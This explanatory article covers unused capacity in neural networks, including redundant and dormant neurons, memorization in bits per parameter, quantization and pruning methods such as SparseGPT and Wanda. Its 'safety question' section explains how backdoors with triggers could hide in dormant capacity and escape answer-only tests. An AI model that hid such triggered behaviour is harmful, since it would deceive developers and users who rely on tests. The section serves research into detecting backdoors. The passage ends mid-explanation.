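# How much unused capacity large neural networks have, and what could occupy it

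## What it means for a network to have unused capacity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the network's errors on example data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Engineers have known for decades that they can delete a large share of a trained network's weights, or round them coarsely, with little visible harm. "Unused capacity" is a loose term for this slack. It matters for cost, since a smaller network is cheaper to run, and for safety, since the slack might hold behaviour that nobody asked for.

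"Unused" can refer to several different properties, and a network can have one without the others. A network small enough to work out by hand shows this.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network takes one temperature reading x, in whole degrees Celsius, and should output "yes" if the reading is above freezing and "no" otherwise. It has two neurons. A neuron multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias, which also counts as a parameter) and applies a fixed rule to the result. The rule here is a common one called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The network multiplies each neuron's output by an outgoing weight, adds the two products and a last bias, and outputs "yes" when the total is zero or more:

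score = a₁ · max(0, b₁x + c₁) + a₂ · max(0, b₂x + c₂) + d

This network has seven parameters. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks of this shape, but with a smooth curve in place of ReLU, because one can prove exactly which of their neurons are dispensable. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron "active" on an input when its output is above zero and "dormant" when its output is zero.

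Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far each score is from what the correct answer requires, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts all seven parameters slightly to lower the average loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Fine-tuning continues this process from already trained weights, on a new and usually smaller data set. If the weather service switched to Fahrenheit, fine-tuning could move the biases c₁ and c₂ from 0 to −32, and the network would then handle the new readings correctly. But it would also start to output "no" for 10 degrees Celsius, which researchers call forgetting.

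The toy has a single layer of neurons, while large networks stack many, each taking the outputs of the one below as its inputs. The transformer, the design behind most language models, combines layers of neurons with attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. If the toy took a week of daily readings instead of a single reading, a head working on Sunday's reading would assign each of the seven days a share, with the shares adding up to one. It would then pass on an average of what it extracted from each day, weighted by those shares. The head's own weights determine how the readings turn into shares. Each attention layer runs many heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

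### Idle, redundant and spare

"Unused capacity" can refer to three things. A part of a network is idle if it never acts, and redundant if it acts but the rest of the network makes up for its loss. The network as a whole has spare capacity if it could store more information than it does, or learn a further task without getting worse at the first.

Suppose training has produced a network with two identical neurons, each with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. The network's last bias is −0.5. The table gives the scores of this network and some altered versions for four readings.

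| Network | −4° | 3° | 20° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical neurons | −0.5 (no) | 5.5 (yes) | 39.5 (yes) | 139.5 (yes) |
| One of the two deleted | −0.5 (no) | 2.5 (yes) | 19.5 (yes) | 69.5 (yes) |
| Both deleted | −0.5 (no) | −0.5 (no) | −0.5 (no) | −0.5 (no) |
| One original neuron, one fault neuron | −0.5 (no) | 2.5 (yes) | 19.5 (yes) | −20.5 (no) |

Both twins are active on every reading above freezing, so neither is idle. Deleting either one changes no answer, but deleting both ruins the network. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time and added up the results would conclude that the network needs none of them. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) calls an attention head "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it leaves performance about the same. The qualification matters because, once one twin is deleted, the other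 is no longer redundant.

Real networks contain looser versions of the twins. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, that together make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the six layers involved, then tested every combination of the six. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. With all six neurons on, it averaged 0.06. Removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The neurons are not copies of each other, since one of them produces most of the effect on its own, but several combinations can compensate for a missing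 neuron.

A network can also actively compensate for a deleted part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to change its contribution and make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this kind of repair is real but imperfect. A small effect after a deletion may therefore mean that the deleted part did little, or that another part compensated for it.

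A measure can also make neurons look unused when the network needs them. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives the example of two on-off neurons where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is on and "no" otherwise. Each neuron's output can be statistically unrelated to the answer, even though the two outputs together determine it completely. Scoring each neuron by how informative it is on its own would then rate both as worthless.

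To illustrate idleness, we need a different second neuron, with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −40 and an outgoing weight of −3. It outputs zero until the temperature passes 40 degrees and then lowers the score, so that any reading of 60 or more comes out as "no". Such readings might occur only when the sensor is broken. Over a year of Norwegian weather, this fault neuron is dormant every day and deleting it changes no answers or scores, but it decides the answer on a faulty reading of 70 degrees.

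*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) calls a neuron "dead" if it never activates on a large and varied collection of text, in this case more than 20 million tokens. The paper notes that a dead neuron may be impossible to activate, or may respond to a pattern too rare to have appeared in the text. Only neurons that nothing can activate are idle in a strong sense.

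A network with few removable parts can still have room to store information. If we keep only one of the twins, its outgoing weight becomes indispensable, because setting it to zero makes every answer "no". But any value from 0.5 upwards gives the right answers, so 1.5550123 works as well as 1. With that weight, the score for a reading of one degree is 1.0550123, and anyone who knew where to look could read a phone number from it. Rounding the weight to a whole number would erase the phone number without changing any answer.

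For real networks, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines capacity as the most information a model can memorize from any training data set. The amount memorized is the number of bits that having the model saves when encoding the data. Unfilled storage is the difference between the model's capacity and what it has already memorized.

This redundancy leaves room for another task, since one of the twin neurons could handle Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, with a switch to select between them. But the fine-tuning described earlier changed both biases and ruined the Celsius answers. Ordinary training does not confine its changes to the redundant parts of a network, so forgetting alone does not show that the network was full. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) restricts the changes explicitly. It deletes the smallest weights of a trained image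 classifier, retrains and freezes the remaining weights, and trains only the freed weights on the next task. A stored mask then selects the right weights for each task.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) connect this kind of unused capacity to storage. They trained a small language model on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish alone with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. A version trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. A version trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. They attribute this to the second version being nearly full, which can't be seen from its number of weights.

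### What a measurement has to state

Farrugia-Roberts lists the few cases in which a neuron can be removed from a one-layer network without changing the output for any input. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero contributes nothing. One with an incoming weight of zero contributes a constant, which can be added to the last bias. Two neurons with the same incoming weight and bias can be merged into one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. With the smooth activation function that Farrugia-Roberts uses, mirror-image pairs can be merged as well. Networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, so nearly all practical claims about unused capacity are approximate and depend on choices that the researcher has to state.

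Whether capacity counts as unused depends partly on the data. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes neurons whose output never varies, and guarantees an unchanged result only over a stated range of inputs. To remove the fault neuron under that guarantee, the range would have to stop at 40 degrees. In language models, which neurons are dormant changes from one input to the next. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than a tenth of the neurons classed as non-activated stayed that way across all the examples of a task. The harm from removing weights also depends on the input. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model, and had it answer questions in its own words. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili, so a test in English alone would have made those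 weights look nearly useless.

Whether capacity counts as unused also depends on the tolerance, meaning how much harm still counts as none and how that harm is measured. Deleting one twin changes no answer but lowers the score at three degrees from 5.5 to 2.5, which is harmless only if nobody uses the score. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Azores were discovered. The full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which they mark as wrong. A more lenient marker might have accepted it, since 1427 is in the fifteenth century. The pruned model also still picked the exact answer from a multiple-choice list, so the deletion did no harm in that format.

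The last is whether retraining is allowed after the deletion. Without it, deleting a twin more than halves that score. Retraining can raise the surviving twin's outgoing weight from 1 to 2, which brings the score back to 5.5. Mallya and Lazebnik rely on the same effect when they delete weights, which lowers accuracy, and then recover most of it with a shorter round of training. Both versions of the test are legitimate. The version without retraining shows which parts the current network does not need, while the version with retraining shows what a smaller network can learn from the available data, starting from what remains of the larger one. If that data contains no broken sensors, retraining will not restore a deleted fault neuron, and the test score will not reflect the loss.

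*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fully specified measure. The measure counts how many independent directions of change in the weights are needed to recover a network's performance, and it specifies a set of probe inputs, a numerical tolerance and a rule against retraining. The count may change if any of these changes, even if the network does not.

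### The safety question

The networks in the first and last rows of the table give identical answers on any reading below 60 degrees. If someone replaced a redundant twin with the fault neuron, no test that checked only the answers on ordinary weather would reveal the change. The fault neuron is a sensible precaution, but a neuron that produces behaviour the network's owner does not want could work the same way.

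Researchers call a planted behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. In one attack that Liu and colleagues reproduced, a face-recognition network identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker, but processes faces without the sunglasses as usual. They inferred from the success of such attacks that the networks must have "spare learning capacity". *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) later formally defined this idea as the ability to memorize irrelevant material on top of the original task. Training might also produce an unwanted behaviour by accident, and it could stay dormant as long as nothing in the tests set it off.

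If a network has unused capacity, could an unwanted behaviour occupy it unnoticed? Could developers prevent that by putting something harmless there instead?

Both questions depend on which kind of unused capacity is meant. Deleting idle neurons would remove a backdoor located only in them, but Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs use. Large networks can represent more features than they have neurons (called superposition), so unused capacity need not come in whole neurons. The toy network's second neuron could take on the Fahrenheit task and would then no longer be redundant. That keeps the fault neuron out only if later training does not overwrite the Fahrenheit task and somebody would notice if it did.

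## How many bits a network can store

Storage is the kind of capacity with the most natural unit, the bit. Researchers measure it by giving a network more and more random data to memorize until the amount it has stored stops rising. The data has to be random because a model can sometimes calculate an answer instead of memorizing it. If a language model gives the right value for 2 to the power 100, for example, it may have done either, and we can't tell which from the answer. Random strings contain nothing to calculate, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them.

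### Measuring storage with random strings

Morris and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Singling out one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. In general, N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V have an entropy, or information content, of

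H = N · S · log₂ V

A model that can predict some of the tokens makes a shorter code possible. A standard technique, arithmetic coding, spends about −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/2,048 costs the full 11. The sum over the whole data set is the code length L, and the saving is what the model has memorized:

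L = −Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

memorized = H − L

If a trained model gave every correct token in a sequence a probability of 1/4, encoding the sequence would take 128 bits instead of 704, so the model would have memorized 576 bits of it.

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger data sets, training a new model each time. The models memorized small data sets completely. Beyond a certain size the total stayed level, and further sequences only spread it more thinly. The capacity is the highest total that any of the data sets produced:

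capacity = max over data sets of (H − L)

Memorization in one model with 1.06 million parameters levelled off at 3.75 million bits, or roughly 3.5 bits per parameter. That is about as much information as 5,300 sequences contain. Across models from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. The same rate predicted how much a model would memorize when the sequence length or vocabulary changed, with an average error of under 2%.

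Ordinary text needs a correction, because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands in for this general knowledge. What the model has memorized of a text x is the number of bits it saves beyond the reference:

memorized(x) = max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

For random strings, the best possible reference gives every token the same probability, so the formula reduces to the simpler one above, apart from the floor at zero.

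The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most. On the two largest data sets, one model had reached only about 80% and 55% of its plateau when training stopped, and the researchers expected both totals to keep rising. Capacity is also defined as the maximum over every possible kind of data, and the experiments used only one kind. The only certain upper limit on what a weight can hold is the number of binary digits the computer uses to store it, so a 16-digit weight can hold at most 16 bits.

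*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how far a reading can fall below the true capacity. It applies the test to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest data set gave a reading of zero. A model trained on real text assigns low probability to random tokens, and this one at first needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence. Training reduced that to about 840 bits as the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens. But the test counts only savings below 704 bits, and no sequence got that far in 16,000 steps. The zero therefore reflects a short training run on too much data, and the paper takes its estimates from the data sets with the highest readings.

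### Why other tests give lower figures

An often quoted figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which tested facts instead of strings. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained language models on short biographies of them. They chose from 67,200 dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The employer determines the place of work, so a person's attributes come to about 47 bits, plus a few for the name. From a model's accuracy on these facts, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits that any model with that accuracy must contain. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store roughly four million such people.

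The figure held for models of different depths and widths, and even for models without the neuron layers between attention layers. But it required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit per parameter.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Grokking is when a network learns to answer new examples well after it has memorized its training examples. To find out when this happens, Song and Ye measured the capacity of their own models, tiny transformers with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They trained the models to match four random input tokens with one random output token, which contained just under 7 bits of information.

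| What the network memorized | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | A million steps | About 3.6 |
| Random sequences, in an adapter (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) | Up to 16,000 steps | 2.00 |
| Invented biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1,000 appearances of each fact | 2 |
| Invented biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 100 appearances of each fact | 1 |
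| Random labels (Song and Ye) | Up to 5,000 passes, with dropout and weight decay | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because the tests count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token in a sequence. Song and Ye count only the output token, although the network also has to distinguish thousands of four-token inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li count a fact once, however many wordings of it the model has to handle.

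Training also affects capacity, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 in the biography experiments shows. Song and Ye trained with dropout, which sets a random fifth of certain signals to zero at each step, and with strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both tend to hinder the memorization of arbitrary details. Song and Ye did not measure how much these settings, the counting and the small size of their models each contribute to the gap with 3.6. The number format cannot explain the gap, because they stored each weight in 32 binary digits and the 3.6 came from models with 16.

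Some material is also more expensive to store. After "the cat sat on the", several words are plausible, and a good model has to give each of them a suitable probability. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed this for the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal summary of the text into probabilities for the next token. If k tokens are equally likely to follow each context, the number of contexts that the layer can store is proportional to

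(number of weights in the layer) / k

The reason is interference between stored contexts. Each one adds a little noise to the predictions for the others, and a context with k possible continuations adds noise to k tokens instead of one. The result is proved for a single layer, up to logarithmic factors, and experiments with larger networks pointed the same way. If four of 2,048 tokens are equally likely, storing that takes about four times the capacity of storing a single certain token, but saves only 9 bits on the next token instead of 11. A network full of ambiguous contexts would therefore store fewer bits per parameter than one full of random strings, even though it would have no more unused capacity.

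The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the kind of content, but all the estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4, far below the 16 or 32 bits of memory that a weight usually occupies.

### An eight-billion-parameter model

Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, which its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity is

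8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

They estimate that the training text was around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. That is less than half a byte per token, and a token is usually several characters long, so the raw text must have been larger. By this measure the model has no spare capacity, because its training data could have filled it many hundreds of times.

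This shows that there was enough material to fill the model, but not that training filled it. A fact that appears only a few times in the text falls far short of the 1,000 appearances that Allen-Zhu and Li needed to reach 2 bits per parameter, and in their experiments worthless text also reduced how many useful facts the model stored. The small bilingual model of Marek and colleagues had unused capacity after 20 training tokens per parameter and seemed nearly full after 17,000. The Llama model had about 1,900, which is between the two, and a threshold from one small model may not apply to a large one.

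The passages a model has memorized are also not a reliable measure of how full it is. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization rose with the size of the data set until it neared the models' capacity, and then fell. They think the models were replacing details of individual passages with general patterns. These patterns also take up capacity, but their measure of memorization excludes them by design.

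The Llama model takes up 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, a common format that stores each parameter in 16 bits, but only 3.6 of those gigabytes could hold memorized data. About 12 of every 16 stored bits therefore carry no information that this test can detect. When Morris and colleagues switched from bfloat16 to float32, which uses 32 bits per parameter, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

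The figure of 12 digits is an average, and the test does not identify which digits they are. A digit may also affect the accuracy of the network's calculations without storing anything about the training data. To find out how much of the number format a network needs, researchers have to change the digits and observe the effect.

### How many digits a network needs

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how a computer stores a number in 32 binary digits. One digit gives the sign, and eight give the exponent, which identifies the nearest power of two below the number. The remaining 23, called the mantissa, give the number's position between that power of two and the next. For example, 25.806 is 1.612875 × 2⁴, so the exponent places it between 16 and 32, and the mantissa gives its position in that range. Setting the last 19 digits to zero turns 25.806 into 25, and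 setting one more to zero turns it into 24.

Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, did this to every weight in nine image classifiers with 8 to 138 million parameters. They set more and more of the last digits to zero until accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell by more than one percentage point. Eight of the nine networks stayed within that limit after losing 18 to 20 of the 32 digits, which left only three to five of the 23 mantissa digits. AlexNet, a network from 2012, stayed within it after losing 24, which removes the whole mantissa and one digit of the exponent and would turn 25.806 into 8.

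These results are weaker evidence of unused capacity in 16-bit weights than they seem. The bfloat16 format keeps the sign and exponent of float32 but drops the last 16 bits of the mantissa. It therefore already omits 16 of the 18 to 20 bits per weight that most of these networks could lose, leaving only two to four. Mei and Stamp also didn't test any language models.

Two to four bits is well short of 12, partly because setting digits to zero is an inefficient way to save space. It leaves the exponent, which takes up half of a bfloat16 number, almost unchanged. Many of a network's weights are of similar size, so their exponents are largely predictable and contain little information, but setting those exponents to zero destroys the weights.

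Quantization avoids storing a separate exponent for every weight. It divides the weights into blocks, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels, though some methods space the levels unevenly. With 4 bits there are 16 levels. If the weights in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.2345 becomes 0.2. The scale acts as an exponent shared by the whole block, so it adds few bits per weight.

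Storing each weight in 8 bits usually does little damage. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of facts, even in models that had reached the limit of 2 bits per parameter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Compared with the original 16-bit models, accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points respectively at 8 bits, but rose by 1.8 and 0.9 points at 6 bits. The paper treats the 6-bit result as no loss rather than an improvement. Changes this small may depend on which way rounding happens to tip the model on questions where it was nearly undecided between answers.

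The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits, and only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Eight bits can represent anything that four can, so the drop almost certainly came from how the 8-bit method or its software handled these models.

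When parameters are rounded to around 4 bits, the measured loss starts to depend on the test. The Finnish study found a loss of one point for a second large model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 quantized models, of the kind that people download to run at home, on the definitions of 429 rare English words. The usual 4-bit version did no detectable harm in any model with at least a billion parameters. But when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their biography models to 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, a loss of about two thirds. Four binary digits can in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, but this rounding method failed to preserve them. Those models were also filled to capacity with facts, and the test covered all of them. A test of rare words or health records covers only a tiny part of what a model has stored, so it can miss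 a lot of damage.

Below 4 bits, scores fall even on ordinary tests. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MobileLLM-1B averaged 61.2% on eight reasoning tests at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 and 41.6% at 2. Singh and colleagues found that at an average of about 2.6 bits, every model under two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of its definitions, while most models above three billion were much less affected. One small model had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. After quantization, it defined the word as a misspelling of "dire" but still used it in fluent sentences, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe".

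Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, would not have revealed this. It measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Singh and colleagues compared two quantized models whose perplexity had risen by nearly the same amount, 44.7% and 47.6%. The first had lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second 43.6%.

All of these experiments round a network's weights after training. Developers can also train a network with coarse weights from the start, so that it learns to work with them. In the coarsest version, every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and can store at most about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained small models this way on invented biographies and found that they could lose more than half of their measured knowledge capacity with almost no change in their loss or benchmark scores. Models with 25 and 50 million parameters first learned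 the facts and then lost most of them before training ended, which the paper attributes to unstable training. It argues that if three-valued weights could not store enough, models of every size would have kept the same share of the facts, because the number of people to remember grew in proportion to the number of weights.

*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about very coarse weights to differences in how researchers test them. It concludes that, for a fixed amount of memory, many coarse weights are generally better than fewer precise ones.

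For most purposes, a language model can do without 10 to 12 of the 16 digits in each weight, which fits the capacity estimates well. This also suggests that some models store less than 3.6 bits per weight, because a network that had stored 3.6 bits in every weight could not keep all of it in 2.6 digits. The larger models that could still define rare words at 2.6 digits per weight either had stored less to begin with or lost information that nobody tested.

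### Factual recall in deployed models

The capacity experiments used small models and artificial data. For models in real use, nobody knows the information content of the training data, but researchers can test how many obscure facts a model gets right. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put together 1,400 increasingly obscure questions, such as when a little-known institution was founded or what field a rarely cited computer scientist works in. A model cannot work out a founding year from other things it has learned. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

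Li tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. The rise is this slow because facts quickly become rarer, so the additional facts that a model with ten times the storage can hold are ones that the web hardly ever mentions.

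Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month after adjusting for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small recent models often match much larger old ones. The scores may have stayed flat because the 2023 models did not have much spare capacity for better training to fill with facts. Another possible reason is that the web still states these facts too rarely for any model to learn them, whatever its capacity.

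The test is somewhat biased towards its own result, because Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions and dropped the ones that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not, about 15%. Models that often decline to answer score lower, regardless of how much they have stored. An estimate of a single model's size from its score can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

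Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights idle on any given token, because each layer contains many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends the token through only a few of them. The idle weights still seem to store facts, even though they might look unused to someone watching a single answer. Among the 41 such models in Li's sample, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, while the number active on each token explained only 41%.

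Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same in a controlled experiment, where the choice of questions could not affect the result. Their mixture-of-experts models had 32 experts and used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Ordinary models, which use every weight for every prediction, stored only 1.3 times as many facts per parameter.

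## Removing weights, neurons and layers from trained models

Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero and leaves the others at full precision, whereas rounding makes every weight coarser. The share of weights at zero is the model's sparsity. If a model performs as well on a test with half of its weights at zero, those weights were unnecessary for what the test covered.

No pruning method can try every set of weights to find the best one to remove, because even a single row of 100 weights offers about 10²⁹ ways of removing half of them. Every method therefore estimates which weights matter least, and a better estimate might allow it to remove more.

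### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, either within each layer or across the whole network. It ignores the inputs that the weights multiply, so it may remove a small weight whose input is very large.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much the loss would rise. By the end of training, small changes to a weight hardly affect the loss, because training has moved the weight close to the bottom of a valley. What matters then is how steep the valley's sides are. If h is the curvature of the loss for a weight w (the second derivative), setting w to zero raises the loss by roughly

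saliency = ½ · h · w²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.0125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, although removing it does four times as much damage.

The formula treats weights as independent, so it can fail to show that removing two weights together does far more damage than removing either one. Testing the twin neurons one at a time has the same problem.

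Two methods from 2023 replace the loss with a more local target. They try to keep the outputs of each layer the same on a small sample of text, usually 128 passages from the web. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, look for a matrix Ŵ that has the required share of zeros and minimizes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Here W is the layer's original weight matrix and X contains its inputs, with one column for each token of the sample. After removing a weight w from a row, the method adjusts other weights in the row to compensate. With the best possible adjustment, the remaining error is

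error = w² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ, where H = XXᵀ

and m is the position of the weight in its row. H records how large each input is and how closely the inputs vary together. If other inputs carry nearly the same information as input m, then [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is large and removing the weight does little damage. SparseGPT works through the matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached. This shortcut saves so much computation that it can prune a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

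Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, leave out the adjustment. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's input over the whole sample (the square root of the sum of its squares). Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row and leaves the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues show that the square of this score equals SparseGPT's error when the inputs are unrelated to each other. They describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to the outputs of one layer instead of the loss of the whole network.

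We can compare these rules on a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weight matrix has the rows (2, 0.3) and (−0.5, 1), so its outputs are 2x₁ + 0.3x₂ and −0.5x₁ + x₂. The sample has two tokens, with inputs (1, 6) and (0, 8), and we want to remove one weight from each row.

Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 and the −0.5. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input. The input sizes are √(1² + 0²) = 1 and √(6² + 8²) = 10. In the first row, the weight of 2 scores 2 and the weight of 0.3 scores 3, so Wanda removes the larger weight. In the second row, it removes the −0.5, as magnitude pruning does. SparseGPT removes the same two weights as Wanda, but also changes the 0.3 to 0.42 and the 1 to 0.97.

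| Method | Rows of the matrix | Outputs for token 1 | Outputs for token 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | (2, 0.3), (−0.5, 1) | 3.8, 5.5 | 2.4, 8 | 0 |
| Magnitude | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 6 | 0, 8 | 9.25 |
| Wanda | (0, 0.3), (0, 1) | 1.8, 6 | 2.4, 8 | 4.25 |
| SparseGPT | (0, 0.42), (0, 0.97) | 2.52, 5.82 | 3.36, 7.76 | 2.72 |

Magnitude pruning does worst because it removes small weights even when their inputs are large. Large language models have many such weights because, above about six billion parameters, a few of their internal signals are around 100 times larger than is typical.

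### Half the weights at zero

The results of pruning depend heavily on the rule used. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B, an open language model from Meta. The original model had a perplexity of 8.35 on Wikipedia articles, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 8.21 after pruning with SparseGPT, but about 43,000 after magnitude pruning, which is not far from guessing at random from the whole vocabulary.

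SparseGPT changes the weights it keeps, so some of its success might come from those changes. Wanda, which doesn't change the weights it keeps, rules this out for at least some models. With half the weights set to zero, average accuracy on seven tests went from 67.08% to 67.03% for LLaMA-2-70B and from 59.7% to 56.2% for the version with seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' more recent result for Qwen3-8B, a loss of 1.1 points in English, is between these two losses.

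A model that can do without half its weights may still store more than half as much information, because the positions of the zeros also carry information, up to one bit per weight. Storing the remaining weights at 4 bits each, plus one bit per position to mark the zeros, takes an average of 3 bits per original weight. Stored this way, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 when all its weights were rounded to 3 bits. At the same total size, dropping half the weights and storing the others more precisely therefore worked slightly better.

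### Removing neurons and layers

Setting scattered weights to zero hardly speeds up a model on ordinary hardware, because the processor still carries out the multiplications. Engineers therefore often remove whole neurons, heads or layers, which leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. This is also a stricter test of unused capacity, because removing a unit removes all its weights, including any that matter.

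Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from two versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, one specialized in mathematics and one in programming. They ran each model on 800 prompts from its own field and on other kinds of prompts, such as everyday conversation, and removed the neurons least specific to the field. They then tested each model before and after a short round of retraining.

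| Neurons removed | Maths accuracy | Maths, retrained | Coding accuracy | Coding, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 85.4% | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 68.3% |

Networks have much less unused capacity at the level of whole neurons than the experiments with single weights would suggest. Removing randomly chosen neurons did more damage, and removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task destroyed performance completely.

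Accuracy also understates the damage. After 30% of its neurons were removed without retraining, the mathematics model still answered 69% of the questions correctly, but 99.7% of its outputs got stuck in repetition or never ended properly. The model often gave the right answer and then failed to stop, and Siam and colleagues counted those outputs as correct.

Removing whole layers is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total:

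total after layer = total before layer + layer's output

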